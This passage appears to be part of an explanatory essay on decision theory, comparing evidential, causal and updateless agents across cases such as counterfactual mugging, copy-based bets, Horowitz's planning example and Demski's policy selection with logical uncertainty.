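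If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, he may be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged himself. Red is then weaker evidence, and his credence in torture is about 86.7%. If avoiding torture is worth $1,000,000 to him, this drop looks worth about $33,000, so EDT recommends paying. But paying only makes red lights more common, and people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't.

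Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that EDT is at fault, since CDT and FDT both tell John to keep his money. They also note that defenders of EDT often point to the wealth of people who take one box, and that the same kind of argument counts against EDT here. But again, the agent goes wrong only if it updates first. Before seeing any light, John gives torture a probability of 1/2 whether or not his policy is to pay, so an updateless EDT agent wouldn't pay either.

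If the lights did not differ in brightness, an EDT agent could avoid the problem by treating seeing red only as news that at least one light is red, because its credence in torture would then be the same either way. Since John never sees two lights of the same brightness, the major views about such credences all agree on 90% and 86.7%.

An EDT agent will also pay to avoid information in a variant of Newcomb's problem, where experimenters will show it what is in the opaque box unless it gives them $1. It knows that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, so the box will probably be empty. If it pays, it will take one box and probably get the million. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling than John's case, because the agent's ignorance improves a later choice. An updateless agent doesn't need to pay, because it would take one box even after seeing the million.

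The results are even stranger if an agent can copy itself and counts copies as thirders do. Suppose it can either give $10 to charity or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning the charity $100. It considers a policy of buying the ticket and, if it wins, making 1,000 copies of itself that don't know the result. Under this policy, most of the agents in its position would have won, so it becomes 10.01/(10.01 + 0.99) = 91% confident that it has won. An EDT agent therefore values the policy at $91 and prefers it to giving the $10, although the policy raises only $1 on average.

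### Counterfactual mugging

An updateless agent does well in all these cases by choosing its policy before the evidence arrives. It is much less clear that the agent does well in counterfactual mugging. In this problem, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $1. On heads, it gives the agent $2, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $1.

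In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a policy of paying gains $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, that policy is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 and refusing is worth nothing, so an updateless agent pays. An agent that has conditioned on tails expects paying to cost $1 and bring it nothing, so it refuses under either EDT or CDT.

The best objection to paying is that the agent accepts a certain loss for the sake of a prize in a world it knows isn't actual. The argument against double counting doesn't support paying, because an agent that refuses the mugger has counted the toss only once and hasn't left out anyone who exists. In the calculator bet, by contrast, the other copies do exist, so an agent that ignores their losses leaves out real money.

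Before the toss, even an agent that updates would have paid up to 50 cents to be bound to pay. A defender can cite this in reply, but it supports binding oneself in advance, which someone who refuses now can also recommend.

Christiano suggests that the disagreement is partly about what the agent cares about. Suppose two copies, A and B, each have a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2, while B's button does nothing. Before the copies know which they are, both want to press. Once A learns that it is A, it has a reason to press only if it still cares about B. Christiano points out that any two agents could gain by agreeing in advance to care about each other, and that copies are in an unusually good position to do so. He thinks the problem becomes confusing if only one copy exists, because it is unclear what "exists" means. That seems too hasty for a coin toss, where the agent can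 see that the coin landed tails.

Even an updateless agent should update on some things before choosing its policy. Suppose the coin in the mugging depends on a hidden bit, and the probability of heads is 75% if the bit is 1 and 25% if it is 0. An agent that always pays still averages $0.50. An agent that looks at the bit first and pays only when it is 1 averages 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

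This works only if the predictor holds the bit fixed at its true value when predicting what the agent would do if the coin had landed the other way. *Doubts about Updatelessness* proves more generally that learning facts the predictor holds fixed never makes an agent do worse on average.

### Good plans and good dispositions

Planning and updating can also conflict when only the accuracy of beliefs is at stake. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, argues that conditioning on one's evidence is a bad plan but a good disposition. In her example, she is buying her son a pet, either a green lizard, a red salamander or a spotted salamander. She likes you to be right, so she will match her choice to your belief about the colour, or toss a coin if you have no opinion. You learn that the pet is a salamander. Conditioning on this leaves you 50% confident that it is red.

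If you were planning ahead, you could do better by planning to become certain of red on learning "salamander". Horowitz would then buy the red one, so you would be perfectly accurate. To assess a plan, you suppose that you carry it out, so you can take into account that you will have learned the evidence and formed the belief that the plan recommends. You can even suppose that the belief is rational, which would mean ignoring any evidence that you were reasoning badly. Each of these suppositions goes beyond the evidence itself, so the best plan may not be to condition on that evidence.

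Horowitz says we judge a disposition from outside, by whether its response to what the person has learned fits their earlier beliefs. Conditioning is good by this standard. Someone who became certain of red on hearing "salamander" would be using information about the plan that the evidence didn't give them.

She recommends taking the planner's view when you decide whether to defer to your future self. If you know something now that your later self will have missed, you should allow for it before adopting the credence you expect to have later. An updateless agent also takes the planner's view when it chooses a policy, although it can still predict what comes next by conditioning on what it sees.

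### When the evidence comes from thinking

An agent can also count evidence twice when it gets that evidence by thinking. Suppose X is true only if two independent statements, Y and Z, are both true, each with probability 1/2. Half of the agent's copies try to prove Y and the other half try to prove Z, and a copy succeeds if its statement is true. One copy proves Y, so its credence in X rises from 1/4 to 1/2. It can now take a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1.50 otherwise.

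If X is true, the copies that worked on Z also have a proof and will bet. If X is false, only the copies that proved Y will bet. Each group counts as making one bet. After updating on its proof, an EDT agent values betting at 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1.50 = $0.25. The policy of betting is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.5 × $1.50 = −$0.25 by the credences the agent held before the proof. The argument is weaker here than in the calculator bet, because the agent has to see its choice as correlated with the choices of copies that proved something different.

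An agent that tries to avoid the problem by never updating on mathematics still has to compute things to choose a policy, and it learns from each computation. An updateless agent needs fixed starting credences, but *CDT=EDT=UDT* describes logical uncertainty as being about how to revise beliefs as one thinks longer. Demski tried for some time to turn logical uncertainty into something fixed, and came to think the approach would probably fail.

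#### Choosing a policy early

Demski's compromise, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, is for the agent to run a logical inductor briefly and use the resulting credences to choose a policy. The policy specifies how to act on the credences the inductor will have after running for longer.

Suppose the mugger uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. If the agent's early credence in each result is 1/2, a policy of paying is worth $0.50, so the agent adopts it and will pay even after calculating the digit and finding that it lost. If its early credence in losing were already 0.7, paying would be worth 0.3 × $2 − 0.7 × $1 = −$0.10, and the agent would refuse.

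An agent using the method also refuses XOR blackmail, and takes one box when it has enough computing power to work out the predictor's forecast before choosing. The agent commits to one box before doing that calculation, and the predictor can foresee the commitment.

The result depends on when the agent chooses. It already knows the digit if it waits too long, but if it chooses too early, it may still take absurd possibilities seriously and agree to pay someone who would have rewarded it had 7 × 8 been 54. A commenter warned that an agent that is too updateless could hand control to beings that don't exist, while one that updates too much could miss chances to cooperate. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" and offers no principle for choosing the moment.

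He admits two other limits. The method fails in the Troll Bridge problem, because the early credences eventually become good enough to include the argument against crossing. The agent also can't reconsider its choice of policy, however much it later learns, unless the policy allows it.

#### What would the agent do if π were different?

The mugger also has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different. *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether this has a clear answer. An agent may calculate π in several ways, some of which look nothing like a calculation of π. The mugger can change the results of the methods it recognises, but the others will still give the true digit.

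Suppose the true digit is the one that wins the $2, and the mugger imagines the other one. An agent that uses a method the mugger overlooked still believes the true digit in the mugger's altered scenario. It expects a policy of paying to cost it almost nothing, so it adopts the policy and gets the $2. An agent that uses a familiar method comes to believe the false digit, refuses to pay, and gets nothing. The mugger is rewarding agents for how they do arithmetic, which seems unfair. The essay concludes that such problems may be more about influencing the predictor's computation than about caring what happens in mathematically impossible worlds.

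#### Observations one cannot plan for

UDT1.01, a later proposal for updateless choice, starts from the fact that an agent can't plan its response to everything it will learn. An observation is plannable if the agent can write down a response to it in advance, as it can for a light turning red. An unplanned observation is one the agent reacts to without a response written in advance. Unplanned observations include the results of calculations the agent makes while choosing a policy, such as an estimate of how well a certain response would do.

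Suppose the agent will make ten yes-or-no observations and then choose between two acts. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of observations, and 2¹⁰²⁴ policies that assign an act to each sequence. If a predictor can respond differently to every policy, the agent can't list all the payoffs, so it has to estimate them. It could also try to plan its response to each estimate, but the plan would then have to cover more cases, and working it out would require further estimates.

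UDT1.01 lets the agent use these estimates when it acts. At each plannable observation, the agent considers making each act slightly more likely and estimates the effect on its total expected utility, including effects in situations it is no longer in, such as heads in the mugging. It then favours the acts with the best overall effect. The aim is for the agent never to do worse, by its own estimates, than if it had committed in advance to a response that ignored these estimates.

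The proposal includes a proof that, if an agent uses a mixture of decision methods at a plannable observation, adding a little more UDT1.01 is at least as good as adding a little more of any other method. The author calls the proof's assumptions "concerningly strong". The author also couldn't make the method work with credences taken directly from a logical inductor, so the method doesn't yet give an agent a way to be updateless while its mathematical beliefs are still changing.
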